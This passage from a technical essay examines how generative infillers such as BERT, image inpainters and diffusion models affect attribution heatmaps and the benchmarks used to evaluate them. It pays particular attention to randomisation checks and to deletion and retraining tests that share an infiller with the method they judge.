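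Infilling can make an explanation insensitive for a different reason. Suppose the infiller puts back exactly the original content with probability $q$. Those infills leave the output at $f(x)$ whatever the classifier, so for any classifier with outputs between 0 and 1,

$$|A_G(M)| \le 1 - q.$$

If $q$ is 0.95, no classifier, trained or random, can give the region a score above 0.05, even if the original content actually appears 95% of the time.

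Researchers still use the randomisation check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier and took the low similarity between heatmaps as a sign that they highlight what the model uses. The check supports only the weaker conclusion that the heatmap depends on the weights. The dock painter's scores are wrong even though they also depend on the classifier.

### Replacing words with BERT's suggestions

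Text suits this check because a language model can assign a probability to every word that might fill a gap. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT, a model trained to guess hidden words, as the infiller. The method hides one word, and BERT assigns a probability to each of the 30,522 entries in its vocabulary. The classifier then processes the sentence with each candidate. The method averages the classifier's outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities, and scores the hidden word by how far the log-odds fall from the original output to this average.

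In one example, a classifier gives the review "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a blank symbol lowers this probability to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Replacing the comma with "not" lowers the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" only a 0.002 probability in that position, so it hardly affects the average over BERT's possible replacements.

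Kim and colleagues skipped candidates with a probability below 0.00001, which left an average of 791 per word. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with the full calculation, so the method has almost no sampling error, and any contamination in its scores must come from BERT's probabilities.

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) applied the randomisation check to a version that uses BERT's ten most likely words. They tested three classifiers for SST-2, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and three for e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They replaced the weights in each classifier's final layer with random ones, then recalculated every word's score using both this version and a simpler method that deletes the word and closes the gap.

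| Change after randomisation | Deletion | Input marginalization |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that changed sign, SST-2 | 71.41% | 62.27% |
| Scores that changed sign, e-SNLI | 56.07% | 49.57% |
| Average change in size, SST-2 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Average change in size, e-SNLI | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Input marginalization was less sensitive than deletion on every measure, but it didn't fail as Guided BackProp had. If the new scores were unrelated to the old ones, and positive and negative scores were equally common, half the signs would change by chance. With input marginalization, about half changed on e-SNLI and more than half on SST-2. The sizes of the scores are clearer evidence of a problem, since they changed about 1.5 times less than with deletion.

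Some words' attribution scores hardly changed. One e-SNLI example pairs "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" with a sentence about preparing cars for racing. When Pham and colleagues hid one word at a time, BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997, "air" 0.9877 and "balloons" 0.9628. The attribution scores for all three words stayed near zero through three randomisations.

Pham and colleagues explain this with an upper limit of $1 - q$ on a word's score, so a word that BERT restores with probability 0.81 can't score above 0.19. This limit holds for differences in probability, but their scores use log-odds. Suppose a classifier gives the original sentence 0.999 and would give 0 with any other word in that place. With $q = 0.81$, the average output is still 0.809, but the base-2 log-odds fall by 7.9. A predictable word can therefore get a large log-odds score when the classifier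 is almost certain. For "hot", whose $q$ is close to 1, the same calculation gives a fall of less than 0.4.

### Predictable words or errors by BERT?

Pham and colleagues call this a theoretical flaw that would remain even with a perfect language model, which makes it a redundancy effect. They are very probably right about "hot", because nearly every real sentence about preparing "___ air balloons" for takeoff has "hot" in the blank. A score near zero correctly measures how little the classifier's output varies when the word varies as it does in real text, but it doesn't show whether the classifier uses the word.

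BERT's errors are harder to judge. Its first guess matched the hidden word about 49% of the time on film reviews, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC, a set of questions about longer passages. For words that people had marked as important, the rates were 41%, 43% and 69%. These high rates don't distinguish redundancy from restoration, because even a perfect infiller would favour the right word wherever the context makes it obvious.

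A better test would compare BERT's confidence with its accuracy. We could collect the gaps where BERT gives its first guess a probability of about 0.9 and count how often the guess is right. If it is right 90% of the time, the low scores in those gaps are probably due to redundancy. If it is right only 70% of the time, BERT gives its first guesses too much probability, and where the guess is the original word, restoration accounts for some of the low score. Pham and colleagues report BERT's average probability only for correct guesses (0.81 to 0.86), so we can't use their figures for this test.

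They do provide evidence that BERT departs from the true distribution. Further training on film reviews reduced its average loss on 1,821 unseen examples from 3.50 to 3.29. This loss is the average negative log probability BERT gives the real word. It is the sum of the natural uncertainty about the word, which no model can remove, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and BERT's. The natural uncertainty is the same for both versions, so the original BERT's divergence must be at least 0.21. The remaining 3.29 is an unknown mixture of uncertainty and error.

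Kim and colleagues had earlier made the same change to the infiller while keeping the classifier fixed. With the original BERT, "film" scored 0.256 and "movie" 0.631. With a version trained further on film reviews, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321. If the second version is closer to $p$ for these sentences, the original BERT made the words look too important, whereas restoration would have made them look not important enough. The original BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, so it may have given "film" and "movie" lower probabilities than a model trained on reviews would.

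Kim and colleagues regard the lower scores as more reasonable because neither word should affect a review's sentiment. A good classifier should ignore both words, but the explanation is supposed to show whether this one does. Two words are also little evidence. If they are typical, predictable words will score even lower as the language models used for infilling improve, which will strengthen the objection by Pham and colleagues.

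Redundancy probably explains most of the near-zero scores for words like "hot", but the overall gap between 62% and 71% may have another cause. Pham and colleagues built their classifiers by training BERT further and adding a final layer. They randomised only that layer, so the layers below kept their trained weights. If those layers represent "balloon" and "balloons" almost identically, swapping one for the other will barely change the output, whatever the final layer contains. BERT may be especially likely to suggest words that the classifier represents similarly, because the infiller and the classifier started from the same weights.

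A classifier with a different origin would help test this. Kim and colleagues trained two older types of network on the same film reviews. Someone could randomise those networks completely and keep BERT as the infiller, but neither study made that comparison.

Deletion might also look more sensitive than it should, because a random layer could respond to the broken sentence rather than to the missing word. This effect is probably small, since deleting one word lowered the trained classifiers' accuracy by only 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points.

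We can test whether a phrase matters by hiding all of it. Kim and colleagues describe filling the gaps one at a time and multiplying BERT's probabilities. With "hot air balloons" hidden, BERT must predict what people might prepare for takeoff, and an aeroplane is an obvious candidate. If the phrase then gets a high score, the classifier responds to it, and the single words scored low because BERT could infer each one from its neighbours. A low score wouldn't settle whether the phrase matters.

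### When a learned infiller passes the check

Lin and colleagues found no such weakness in a table of wine measurements. They trained a network on 11 measurements to predict whether a white wine had a rating above 6, and used a variational autoencoder to fill in hidden columns. They then randomised the whole network layer by layer, starting at the output. The correlation between the old and new attribution scores fell to nearly zero for the infilling method but stayed around 0.5 for two gradient-based methods. A learned infiller therefore doesn't always make an explanation insensitive to the classifier.

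However, correlation can miss the problem because it does not depend on the size of the scores. If an infiller shrinks every score to a tenth of its correct value, the correlation stays the same. If it restores nearly everything, the tiny scores that remain may be mostly noise, and their correlation will be near zero, which counts as a pass. Pham and colleagues also reported the change in size, which reveals this failure.

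Even with a perfect infiller, two classifiers get the same scores if they agree on all realistic inputs. Lin and colleagues confirmed this with two models that read different copies of one feature. The models' Shapley values were practically the same with infills from the true conditional distribution, but could differ widely with fixed values. Unchanged scores therefore don't prove that the infiller is bad.

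The same paper proves a bound that also covers imperfect infillers. Let $d$ be the largest difference between two classifiers' outputs on realistic inputs, and let $Q$ be the share of infills that produce realistic inputs. For outputs between 0 and 1, the argument limits the difference between their average outputs to

$$Qd + (1 - Q).$$

If the classifiers agree on all realistic inputs, $d$ is zero. Their average outputs can still differ by up to 0.1 if one infill in ten is unrealistic. That difference would come entirely from inputs that never occur in real data, so a score that changes with the classifier can also mislead.

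### Changing the infiller

The smallest change to an infiller is a new random seed, and comparing results across seeds measures only the noise from drawing a limited number of infills. Some seed tests don't measure even that, because the seed changes something other than the infills. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME five times on each of 1,000 images and found that the heatmaps agreed more closely with one another when an inpainter filled the hidden regions than when grey patches covered them. But the seed changed which regions LIME hid, and the same inpainter filled them every time. If that inpainter always restored white fur, all five heatmaps would show the fur as unimportant, and the bias would make them agree more.

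Agarwal and Nguyen also replaced DeepFill-v1 with its successor, DeepFill-v2, and report that the overall results didn't change significantly. They give no figures for this comparison, and individual heatmaps could change a lot even if the averages over many images stayed similar. The two inpainters came from the same developers, so they are likely to share some weaknesses.

Infillers with completely different designs can still share an error if they learned from similar data. Two infillers trained on the sailing club's archive would both paint boats too often for the harbour camera, so the boat reader's two scores would agree perfectly and both be 0.375 too low. For any two infillers, $G_1$ and $G_2$,

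$$A_{G_1}(M) - A_{G_2}(M) = \sum_z f(x_V, z)\left[G_2(z \mid x_V) - G_1(z \mid x_V)\right].$$

The true distribution $p$ doesn't appear in this difference, so an error that both infillers make cancels out.

Changing the training data therefore reveals more than changing the design. A third infiller trained on the harbour camera's own photographs would give about 0.575 and expose the disagreement. At the time of their study, Agarwal and Nguyen knew of no public inpainters for both of their datasets except the two DeepFill models. Many more exist now, but two large image generators from different companies may have been trained on many of the same pictures.

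If two infillers give different results for a photograph, at least one of them is wrong for it. Looking at the infills may show why, and held-out residuals can show which infiller does better on average.

Including a crude infiller can also help. Kim and colleagues tried choosing replacement words by their overall frequency, ignoring the sentence, and judged the resulting highlights misleading. But such an infiller can't use "air balloons" to predict that the missing word is "hot". If "hot" scored near zero with BERT and high with random common words, the classifier would have to be responding to something in that position. It might be responding to the loss of "hot" or to the nonsense that replaced it. Testing other replacements that make sense, such as "large", would help to tell which.

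### Classifiers that use a known feature

A random network differs from a trained one in every respect, so comparing them can't show whether a heatmap highlights the right thing. Researchers can test that with classifiers that have to use a particular feature. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes images that contain both a shape and a digit, with one model trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. A good heatmap should move from one object to the other when the model changes. Guided BackProp passed this check, although it had failed the original one with random networks. The paper concludes that the result of a randomisation check depends on the data.

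In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) planted features to test methods that edit an image until the classifier changes its prediction. These methods don't produce attribution scores, but they also use a generative model to keep the edits realistic. One classifier learned from face photographs in which a mark like a copyright tag tended to appear with smiles. Another learned from tissue samples in which all the malignant cases came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. A third was meant to classify a small square by brightness but learned to use the background instead.

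All four methods in the comparison used the same kind of diffusion model, but their results for the third classifier differed widely. Among the edits that changed the classifier's prediction, Bender and colleagues counted how often the dominant feature had changed, relative to how often it truly dominated. The result was 0% for one method, 7% and 37% for two others, and 104% for their own. The method that reached 37% changed the classifier's prediction for only 3.4% of the images. Since the generator and classifier were the same for all four, the differences came from how each method searched for an edit. Anyone swapping models in a deletion or preservation search should therefore keep the search procedure fixed too.

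They also changed the classifier while keeping the edited images. They trained a second network to imitate the first, starting from different random weights, and checked whether the same edits changed its answer. With their method, 96.1% did. Without the diffusion model, the figure fell to 41.4%, which suggests that many of the edits made without it depended on quirks of the first network.

A planted feature can test an infiller in a similar way, but knowing that a classifier uses the feature doesn't tell us the correct score. Suppose a smile classifier gives a photograph 0.95 with a tag and 0.15 without one, and 90% of photographs with this face and background have the tag. A perfect infiller paints the tag 90% of the time, so the average output is 0.87 and the tag's score is only 0.08. An infiller trained without the tag leaves it out, so the tag's score is 0.80. This higher score is further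 from the correct one, but it makes the classifier's fault much easier to see.

The person who plants the tag also controls how often it appears. If a random half of the test photographs have it, the average output over real completions is 0.55 and the correct score is 0.40. The experimenter then knows both how the classifier uses the tag and the true distribution, and can calculate any contamination directly. For a second classifier, trained on photographs with randomly placed tags, the tag's score should be close to zero because the tags carry no information about the class.

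Passing this test would be encouraging but limited evidence. A randomly placed tag has no connection with the scene around it, so the infiller has no clues for restoring it. Because a boat does leave clues, such as reflections and a wake, an infiller that handles tags correctly may still paint boats too often.

### Why the error has no unique split

After all these swaps, it is tempting to ask how much of a wrong score comes from the classifier and how much from the infiller. Written as a sum, the error is

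$$A_G(M) - A_p(M) = \sum_z f(x_V, z)\left[p(z \mid x_V) - G(z \mid x_V)\right].$$

Every term in the error multiplies the classifier's output by the infiller's deviation from $p$. The error disappears if the infiller matches $p$ or if the classifier gives every completion the same output, so it can't be divided into a separate share for each model.

The dock painter differs from $p$ by the same amount whichever classifier we explain, but its error is +0.305 for the boat reader, −0.275 for the classifier that mistakes docks for boats, and zero for the water reader.

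Changing the models one at a time doesn't produce a split either, because each model's share depends on which one we change first. The water reader with the restoring infiller scores 0, and the boat reader with the dock painter scores 0.88. If we change the classifier first, the score rises by 0.05, and changing the infiller then adds 0.83. If we change the infiller first, the score stays at 0, and changing the classifier then adds the full 0.88.

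Averaging the two orders, as a Shapley value would, gives the classifier 0.465 and the infiller 0.415. This rule divides the total consistently, but the shares depend on the starting pair. If we instead start with the water reader and the dock painter and end with the boat reader and the restoring infiller, the total change is only 0.05. The classifier's share is still 0.465, but the infiller's is now −0.415.

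We can still measure the classifier's output for each kind of infill and, separately, how often the infiller produces each kind. To calculate the error from these measurements, we also need to know how often each kind appears in real photographs with the same visible part, which we cannot learn by swapping classifiers or infillers.

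## Judging benchmark results when the test also uses an infiller

Researchers who propose an infilling method usually support it with benchmark scores. There is no correct heatmap to compare with, so many benchmarks remove the regions that the heatmap ranks highest and measure how the classifier responds. The benchmark must also fill the gaps this leaves, and how it fills them can determine which method scores best.

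The most common benchmark is the deletion test, also known as pixel flipping. It removes the region with the highest score, runs the classifier, and continues down the ranking. If the ranking is good, the class probability should fall quickly. The result is usually summarised as the area under the curve of probability against the share of the image removed, where lower is better. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, filled the removed pixels with a simple inpainting algorithm to avoid visible artefacts. A 2024 paper by Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, which Bender and colleagues cite, focuses on separating the choice of fill from the rest of the procedure.

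### When the wrong heatmap wins

In the earlier boat example, the correct scores were 0.575 for the boat and 0.30 for the shoreline, but the heatmap made with the infiller that painted a boat 80% of the time ranked the shoreline first. Suppose the class probability starts at 0.90 and a deletion test removes only each heatmap's top-ranked region from the image.

| Infiller used by the test | Correct heatmap (removes the boat) | Wrong heatmap (removes the shoreline) |
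|---|---|---|
| Matches real photographs | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Boat 80% of the time | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The correct heatmap scores much better than the wrong one when the test uses a perfect infiller. When the test uses the same faulty infiller as the method, the wrong heatmap scores better, because the infiller usually replaces the removed boat with another boat.

By the definition of the attribution score, the average output after the test removes a region $M$ and fills it with $G$ is $f(x) - A_G(M)$, so removing the region with the highest $A_G(M)$ gives the lowest average output. A method that ranks regions by $A_G(M)$ removes that region first, and no other method can beat it on this step, however wrong $G$ is. This is not guaranteed when the test removes several regions together, but the method is likely to keep some of its advantage.

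### BERT as both method and test

Kim and colleagues reported that input marginalization, which uses BERT to replace a hidden word, gave better explanations than replacing the word with a blank symbol. Their deletion test also used BERT. Pham and colleagues reproduced this result, then added a test and an explanation method that delete words without replacing them. Both tests removed words one at a time until a fifth of the text was gone. The BERT test replaced each removed word with the word BERT predicted as most likely.

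| Data and test (lower is better) | Input marginalization | Padding symbol | "Unknown" symbol | Plain deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, test uses BERT | 0.4922 | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
| SST-2, test deletes words | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | 0.4241 |
| e-SNLI, test uses BERT | 0.2816 | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |
| e-SNLI, test deletes words | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | 0.2506 |

Input marginalization is the best of the four methods whenever the test uses BERT as the infiller, and the worst whenever the test deletes words. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, it beats plain deletion by 0.014 in the BERT test but trails it by 0.049 in the deletion test.

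Predictable words probably explain part of the reversal. If BERT's first guess is the original word, the BERT test puts that word back and the classifier's output doesn't change. Input marginalization gives such words scores near zero, so it rarely ranks them first. The other methods don't use BERT, and each time they rank one of these words highly, a step of the test leaves the output unchanged.

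The deletion test has the opposite bias. It favors plain deletion because it removes words in exactly the same way. So the deficit of 0.049 is no fairer a measure of input marginalization than the lead of 0.014. The two methods that use symbols don't exactly match either test, and they also beat input marginalization when the test deletes words. This is only weak evidence against input marginalization, though, because a meaningless symbol is closer to a deleted word than to one of BERT's suggestions.

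Pham and colleagues found the same reversal on SST-2 when they replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a related language model. They appear to have switched models in both the method and the test, so the two still shared an infiller. Scoring a BERT-based method with a RoBERTa-based test would be more informative. They also point out that the bias applies in principle to other removal-based tests, such as insertion tests, which put the top-ranked words back one by one.

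### Training a new classifier on what remains

In a deletion test, the classifier may also fail because the altered input looks unlike the data it was trained on. Retraining tests try to avoid this problem. The best known, remove and retrain (ROAR), removes the highest-scoring words or pixels from every training and test example, trains a new classifier on the altered data, and measures its accuracy. Since the new classifier was trained on altered examples, the altered test inputs resemble its training data. Low accuracy then suggests that the explanation found the informative parts.

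Pham and colleagues ran this test on SST-2 for input marginalization, plain deletion and LIME, training five classifiers for each setting. With nothing removed, accuracy was 92.6%.

| Words removed | Plain deletion | Input marginalization | LIME | LIME with BERT | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, deleted | 74.6% | 76.2% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 89.2% |
| 20%, deleted | 68.9% | 70.1% | 75.3% | 72.2% | 87.8% |
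| 30%, deleted | 67.9% | 66.5% | 77.5% | 70.8% | 85.6% |
| 10%, replaced by BERT | 76.8% | 77.4% | 78.1% | 74.1% | 89.4% |
| 20%, replaced by BERT | 72.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 70.4% | 88.2% |
| 30%, replaced by BERT | 67.6% | 67.7% | 70.6% | 70.5% | 85.2% |

Plain deletion and input marginalization both do far better than random selection, but they hardly differ from each other. Plain deletion does significantly better in one of the six comparisons between them (p = 0.037), and neither method does significantly better in the other five. If there were no real difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 26%, so this result is weak evidence that plain deletion is better. Input marginalization gains no clear advantage when the retraining test uses BERT to fill the gaps. A shared infiller therefore doesn't always produce a visible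 bias, perhaps because the retrained classifier adapts to the words BERT fills in.

Plain deletion matched human annotations better than input marginalization did on all three datasets. Pham and colleagues measured the overlap between the words each method highlighted and the words annotators had marked, dividing the number of words in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was 0.276 for plain deletion and 0.238 for input marginalization on film reviews, and 0.089 and 0.044 respectively on MultiRC's questions about longer passages. On e-SNLI, counting only words that all three annotators had marked, it was 0.341 for plain deletion and 0.281 for input marginalization.

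This comparison counts low scores for redundant words as mistakes. MultiRC's annotators marked whole sentences, including words that readers could guess from their neighbours, and input marginalization gives those words low scores by design. It highlighted only 6% of the words in MultiRC, while people marked 16% and plain deletion highlighted 27%. On film reviews, people had marked 51% of the words it highlighted, compared with 48% for plain deletion, but it missed more of the human-marked words. Human marks also show what people consider important, which may differ from what the classifier uses.

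### Why BERT helped LIME

LIME hides about half the words at once. This lowers the classifiers' accuracy by 16 to 26 percentage points, whereas deleting a single word lowers it by less than 5, so a realistic infill has much more lost accuracy to recover. Pham and colleagues filled each of LIME's gaps with BERT's most likely word and repeated the retraining tests.

The new classifiers were then less accurate in every setting, which counts as an improvement. Their accuracy was lower by 1.5, 3.1 and 6.6 points at the three removal levels when the test deleted words, and by 4.0, 3.0 and 0.1 points when it used BERT as the infiller. A shared infiller can't explain these improvements, since they also appear when the test has no infiller.

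LIME with BERT did no better than plain deletion at 20% and 30% when the test deleted words. Its overlap with human marks on film reviews was slightly lower than ordinary LIME's, 0.317 against 0.319, and further training of BERT on film reviews didn't change this. The evidence suggests that infills help a method that would otherwise give the classifier badly broken sentences, but does not yet show that they help methods that remove one word at a time.

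### Clues that removal leaves behind

With ordinary LIME, the new classifiers were unexpectedly 2.2 points more accurate after LIME deleted 30% of the words than after it deleted 20%. That gap is large compared with the standard deviation of 0.7 or 0.8 in each setting. Although deleting more words can't add information about a review, the choice of which words to delete can reveal its label.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) describes one way a retrained classifier can still infer the label after the highest-scoring features are removed. In a positive review, praise has high scores and is removed first, while any criticism stays. The reverse happens in a negative review, so a new classifier can learn that leftover praise indicates a negative review. Images have a similar problem, because parts of an object can have negative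 scores when they are even better evidence for another class. Cai and colleagues call this the sign issue and suggest keeping the highest-scoring features and removing the rest, so that high accuracy indicates a good explanation.

On three small image datasets with 90% of the features removed, the usual retraining test rated all three of Cai and colleagues' gradient-based methods worse than random selection. When the test kept the top features instead, Integrated Gradients, a path-based method that follows a straight line from a reference image, came first every time, as they had expected from theory. But the winner again used the same fill as the test, which replaced the removed pixels with Integrated Gradients' reference image.

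Cai and colleagues defend this arrangement, arguing that an explanation measured against one reference has to be tested against that reference, and that a different fill can itself bias the result. They also object that generative fills give up precise control over what the test changes. Their first argument is right if a score is read narrowly, as the effect of replacing a region with a particular kind of content. But most people read a heatmap as a statement about the classifier, and a ranking that scores best only when the test uses its own fill doesn't support that reading. Using the same fill for the explanation and the test also doesn't guarantee a good score. On SwinT, a larger image classifier, Integrated Gradients did about as well as random selection under the same kind of test.

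The shape of the mask can reveal the class too. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) trained a network on masks alone and found that they carried almost as much information about the class as the altered images did. When a test fills every gap with one fixed colour, the new classifier can learn from the mask's outline. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example in which an earlier method reached 72% accuracy while keeping a single pixel from an irrelevant part of the image. That method trained its feature selector and classifier together, so the pixel's position could encode the class.

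One remedy is to estimate each missing pixel from its neighbours and add noise, which makes the outline harder to recover. Qin and colleagues point out that this doesn't work when very few pixels remain. Instead, they use generative models to rebuild a complete image from the selected pixels, then pass it to the original classifier.

This may only move the information leak to the generator. Qin and colleagues train their generators partly to make the classifier return its original prediction, so training rewards a generator for producing features of that class from any clue it receives, including the position of the selected pixels. Giving the generator the correct mask with pixel values from an unrelated image would test this. If the classifier still recovered the original class, the information would have to come from the mask.

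### Image scores with and without a shared infiller

Chang and colleagues tested their method on 1,533 photographs by removing pixels in order of importance and filling them with the same inpainter that had produced their heatmaps. Their method needed the fewest pixels to lower the class score by a given amount. They acknowledge that it may be "better adapted" to a test with this inpainter, but note that versions of their method with two other context-based fills also beat grey, blur and noise. This makes it less likely that their method did best only because the test used the same inpainter. But all three fills draw on the surrounding pixels, so they may restore the same things.

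Two of their other tests used no infiller. The first drew a box around the highlighted pixels and counted an error when the box overlapped too little with the labelled object. Their method had an error rate of 57.0% over 50,000 images, worse than the 46.9% from placing the same box in the centre of every image. Of their variants, the one that filled gaps with the average of nearby pixels had the lowest error rate, at 46.7%.

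The other test, the saliency metric, crops the image to the box, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it. If the box covers a share $a$ of the image and the classifier gives the crop a probability $p$, the score is

$$\log \max(a, 0.05) - \log p,$$

and lower is better. Here the same method came first, with −0.021. The next best method scored 0.076 and the true object boxes scored 0.392.

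Both results can be right, because the tests reward different things. Chang and colleagues did not expect their compact heatmaps to match the large boxes that people draw. The saliency metric rewards compactness, since halving the box lowers (improves) the score by 0.69 if the probability stays the same. An inpainter that copies feathers into the background can also make a heatmap more compact, so leaving the infiller out of the test doesn't remove its influence on the heatmap. The metric does limit this effect, because the classifier has to recognise the crop without any infilling.

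Highlighting the object is also weak evidence that a heatmap explains the classifier. In experiments by Kavak and Wachinger, the highest-scoring pixel from Guided BackProp lay on the object 84% of the time, but its heatmaps were almost identical whichever class they were meant to explain.

Agarwal and Nguyen used similar tests to measure the effect of adding an inpainter to three existing methods. Their deletion test set pixels to zero, so it did not share an infiller with the inpainting versions of the methods. The table gives their results for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The third method is their simplified form of Fong and Vedaldi's deletion search.

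| Method and original fill | Localisation error, original fill | Localisation error, inpainter | Deletion score, original fill | Deletion score, inpainter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square, grey | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.1996 | 0.1769 |
| LIME, grey | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.1355 | 0.1171 |
| Simplified deletion search, blur | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.1530 | 0.1311 |

The localisation gains are small. For the deletion search, error fell from 24.4% to 24.03%, a difference of about seven of the 2,000 test images, which chance could easily produce. Fong and Vedaldi's original version had an error of 29.35%, so simplifying the method reduced error by nearly five points, while adding the inpainter reduced it by less than half a point. The sliding square's error fell by three points, but only to about that of a box around the whole picture, which Agarwal and Nguyen report as both 38.56% and 39.7%.

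The deletion scores are better evidence for inpainting. Random heatmaps scored 0.2083. Each method scored below that, and using the inpainter lowered its score by another 0.018 to 0.023. All three methods also improved on a second dataset of scenes. The grey versions of the sliding square and LIME still scored worse than the inpainted versions, even though they had the advantage of a fill much like the test's. The remaining doubt is about the test itself, because photographs with missing pixels can confuse a classifier for reasons unrelated to the object.

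### Testing heatmaps with Stable Diffusion

In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf use an inpainter only in the test. They find the classifier's second-ranked class for a photograph, mask the patches that the heatmap ranks highest, and prompt Stable Diffusion to fill them with that class. The heatmap succeeds if the classifier's top-ranked class changes to the requested one. An arbitrary change, such as from a dog to a jigsaw puzzle, doesn't count.

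None of the heatmap methods in the comparison uses Stable Diffusion, so none shares an infiller with the test. The test still depends on what Stable Diffusion can draw, so it includes several safeguards. For each class, the generator makes 20 images from the class name, and the class stays in the test only if the classifier recognises at least half of them. This left 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for two of the classifiers and 704 for a third. The test masks patches because Stable Diffusion handles scattered single pixels badly. It also masks at most 50% of the image, because with larger masks the generator often produces the requested class by adding another object.

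The last safeguard checks where the evidence for the new class lies. The test reruns the heatmap method on the edited photograph for that class. It then calculates what share of the most important pixels lies either in the filled area or in places that already supported the class, and multiplies the result by this share.

Even with these safeguards, the infiller can add an extra object in smaller masks too. If a heatmap wrongly highlights empty grass and Stable Diffusion paints a second animal there, the classifier may switch to the new animal's class even though the original animal is intact. The location check won't catch this, because the new animal is inside the filled area.

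The location check also relies on the heatmap method that the test is supposed to judge. A useless method that highlights the centre of every image, whatever the class, would always get a perfect score on this check because its most important pixels never move. Such a method could still fail the main part of the test, but the check would not expose it. A separate object detector would locate the new evidence more independently.

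Cohen and colleagues judge their test partly by how well it separates real heatmaps from randomly chosen pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average separation was 0.49, 0.55 and 0.69 for three convolutional networks, compared with 0.43, 0.42 and 0.32 for the best of the older tests. For a vision transformer, their test scored 0.57 and a blur-based test scored 0.59. But randomly chosen pixels leave many small holes, while a heatmap centred on an object leaves one large hole, which gives Stable Diffusion more room to generate new content. Some of the separation may therefore reflect the shape of the mask. Comparing each heatmap with a randomly placed region of the same size and shape would show how much of the separation is due to shape.

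They also ran a user study with 22 people and 656 responses, using images for which their test and an older one ranked different heatmaps higher. People overwhelmingly chose the heatmap that the new test ranked higher. This supports the claim that the new test ranks explanations higher when people find them convincing. It can't show that those explanations are correct, because the participants couldn't see what the classifier used.

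### Replacing tumours with healthy tissue

Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, applied a similar idea to microscope images of lymph nodes. They trained a diffusion model only on normal tissue, then used it to fill the areas that a heatmap marked as important for a tumour classifier, starting with the most important. They judged a heatmap good if this made the tumour probability fall quickly.

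The test was evaluated against a ranking of seven heatmap methods, which was based on how well each matched tumours outlined by experts and was treated as correct. The test put five of the seven methods in the right place. The best of the older fills, which included black, blur and the average colour, put three in the right place.

The difference is less impressive than it sounds, because the new test's advantage consists entirely of ordering five methods that nearly tied. Their overlaps with the outlines were between 0.644 and 0.648, so their "correct" order depends on differences of a few thousandths. The best method, with an overlap of 0.690, and the worst, with 0.426, ranked correctly with every fill.

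The reference ranking also measures how well heatmaps match the tumour outlines, rather than how well they show what the classifier relies on. If the classifier had learned to recognise a stain common on slides with tumours, a heatmap that correctly marked the stain would match the outlines poorly. An infilling model trained only on normal tissue strengthens this preference for heatmaps that cover the tumour, because it replaces tumour with healthy tissue wherever the heatmap marks it. The test therefore tends to reward the same heatmaps as the reference ranking.

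Afshar and colleagues also report that their infills were much closer to the originals than other fills, with an LPIPS distance of 0.038 for the first areas filled, compared with 0.070 for blur. They take a low distance as a sign of realism, whereas Agarwal and Nguyen, in their bird-removal test, took a high LPIPS distance as a sign that the bird was gone. Neither interpretation is reliable on its own, since an infiller that restored every tumour exactly would have a distance of zero.

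### Replacing the generator with noise

An explanation method and its test can share more than an infiller. Kavak and Wachinger describe DiffIG, a method with a component trained to predict scores on the same test later used to evaluate the method. Without guidance from that component, DiffIG still kept 96% to 99% of its best score, so averaging over many paths probably accounted for most of its performance.

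Kavak and Wachinger's experiments concern path-based methods, such as Integrated Gradients and DiffIG, not infilling. They are relevant here for how they separate the generator's contribution from that of everything else that changed with it.

Integrated Gradients traditionally follows a straight line from a black image to the photograph being explained. Generative versions start from a noise image that a generator has matched to the photograph, and follow a curved path of increasingly realistic images. When such a version scores better, the gain could come from starting with noise instead of black, from matching the noise to the photograph, or from following the curved path.

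Kavak and Wachinger made three changes, one at a time. They first straightened the path but kept the same starting image. Next they shuffled the starting images among the photographs, which kept the same set of noise images but no longer paired each photograph with its own. Finally they dropped the generator and drew fresh Gaussian noise. They did this for two generators, with three datasets, two classifiers and up to nine measures, giving 48 statistical comparisons per generator at each step.

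Replacing the curved path with a straight one improved the results for one generator, a diffusion model, in 33 of 48 comparisons and worsened them in 3. For the other generator, PixelDiT, the straight path won 10 comparisons and the curved path won 13. Shuffling the starting images improved the results in 33 of 96 comparisons and worsened them in 7. A single draw of Gaussian noise beat the diffusion model's full method in 40 comparisons and never lost. It beat PixelDiT's full method in 23 and lost in 5. The generators therefore brought no consistent benefit, although PixelDiT kept an advantage on a few measures.

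The deletion test filled removed pixels with the average colour of the dataset, so neither generator gained an advantage from the test using the same fill as its explanations. That colour is fairly close to the mean of the Gaussian noise, which may give noise an unfair advantage over a black starting image. This is less likely to explain why noise beat the generators, because their starting images were also noise.

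Kavak and Wachinger recommend this kind of step-by-step comparison before crediting a generator with an improvement. The equivalent for an infilling method would keep the classifier, masks and test fixed and change only the fill. The first version would use grey or blur, the second realistic content generated for a different photograph, and the third content generated for the photograph itself. If the second did as well as the third, the gain would come from realistic texture, and fitting the infill to its surroundings would have added nothing the test could measure.

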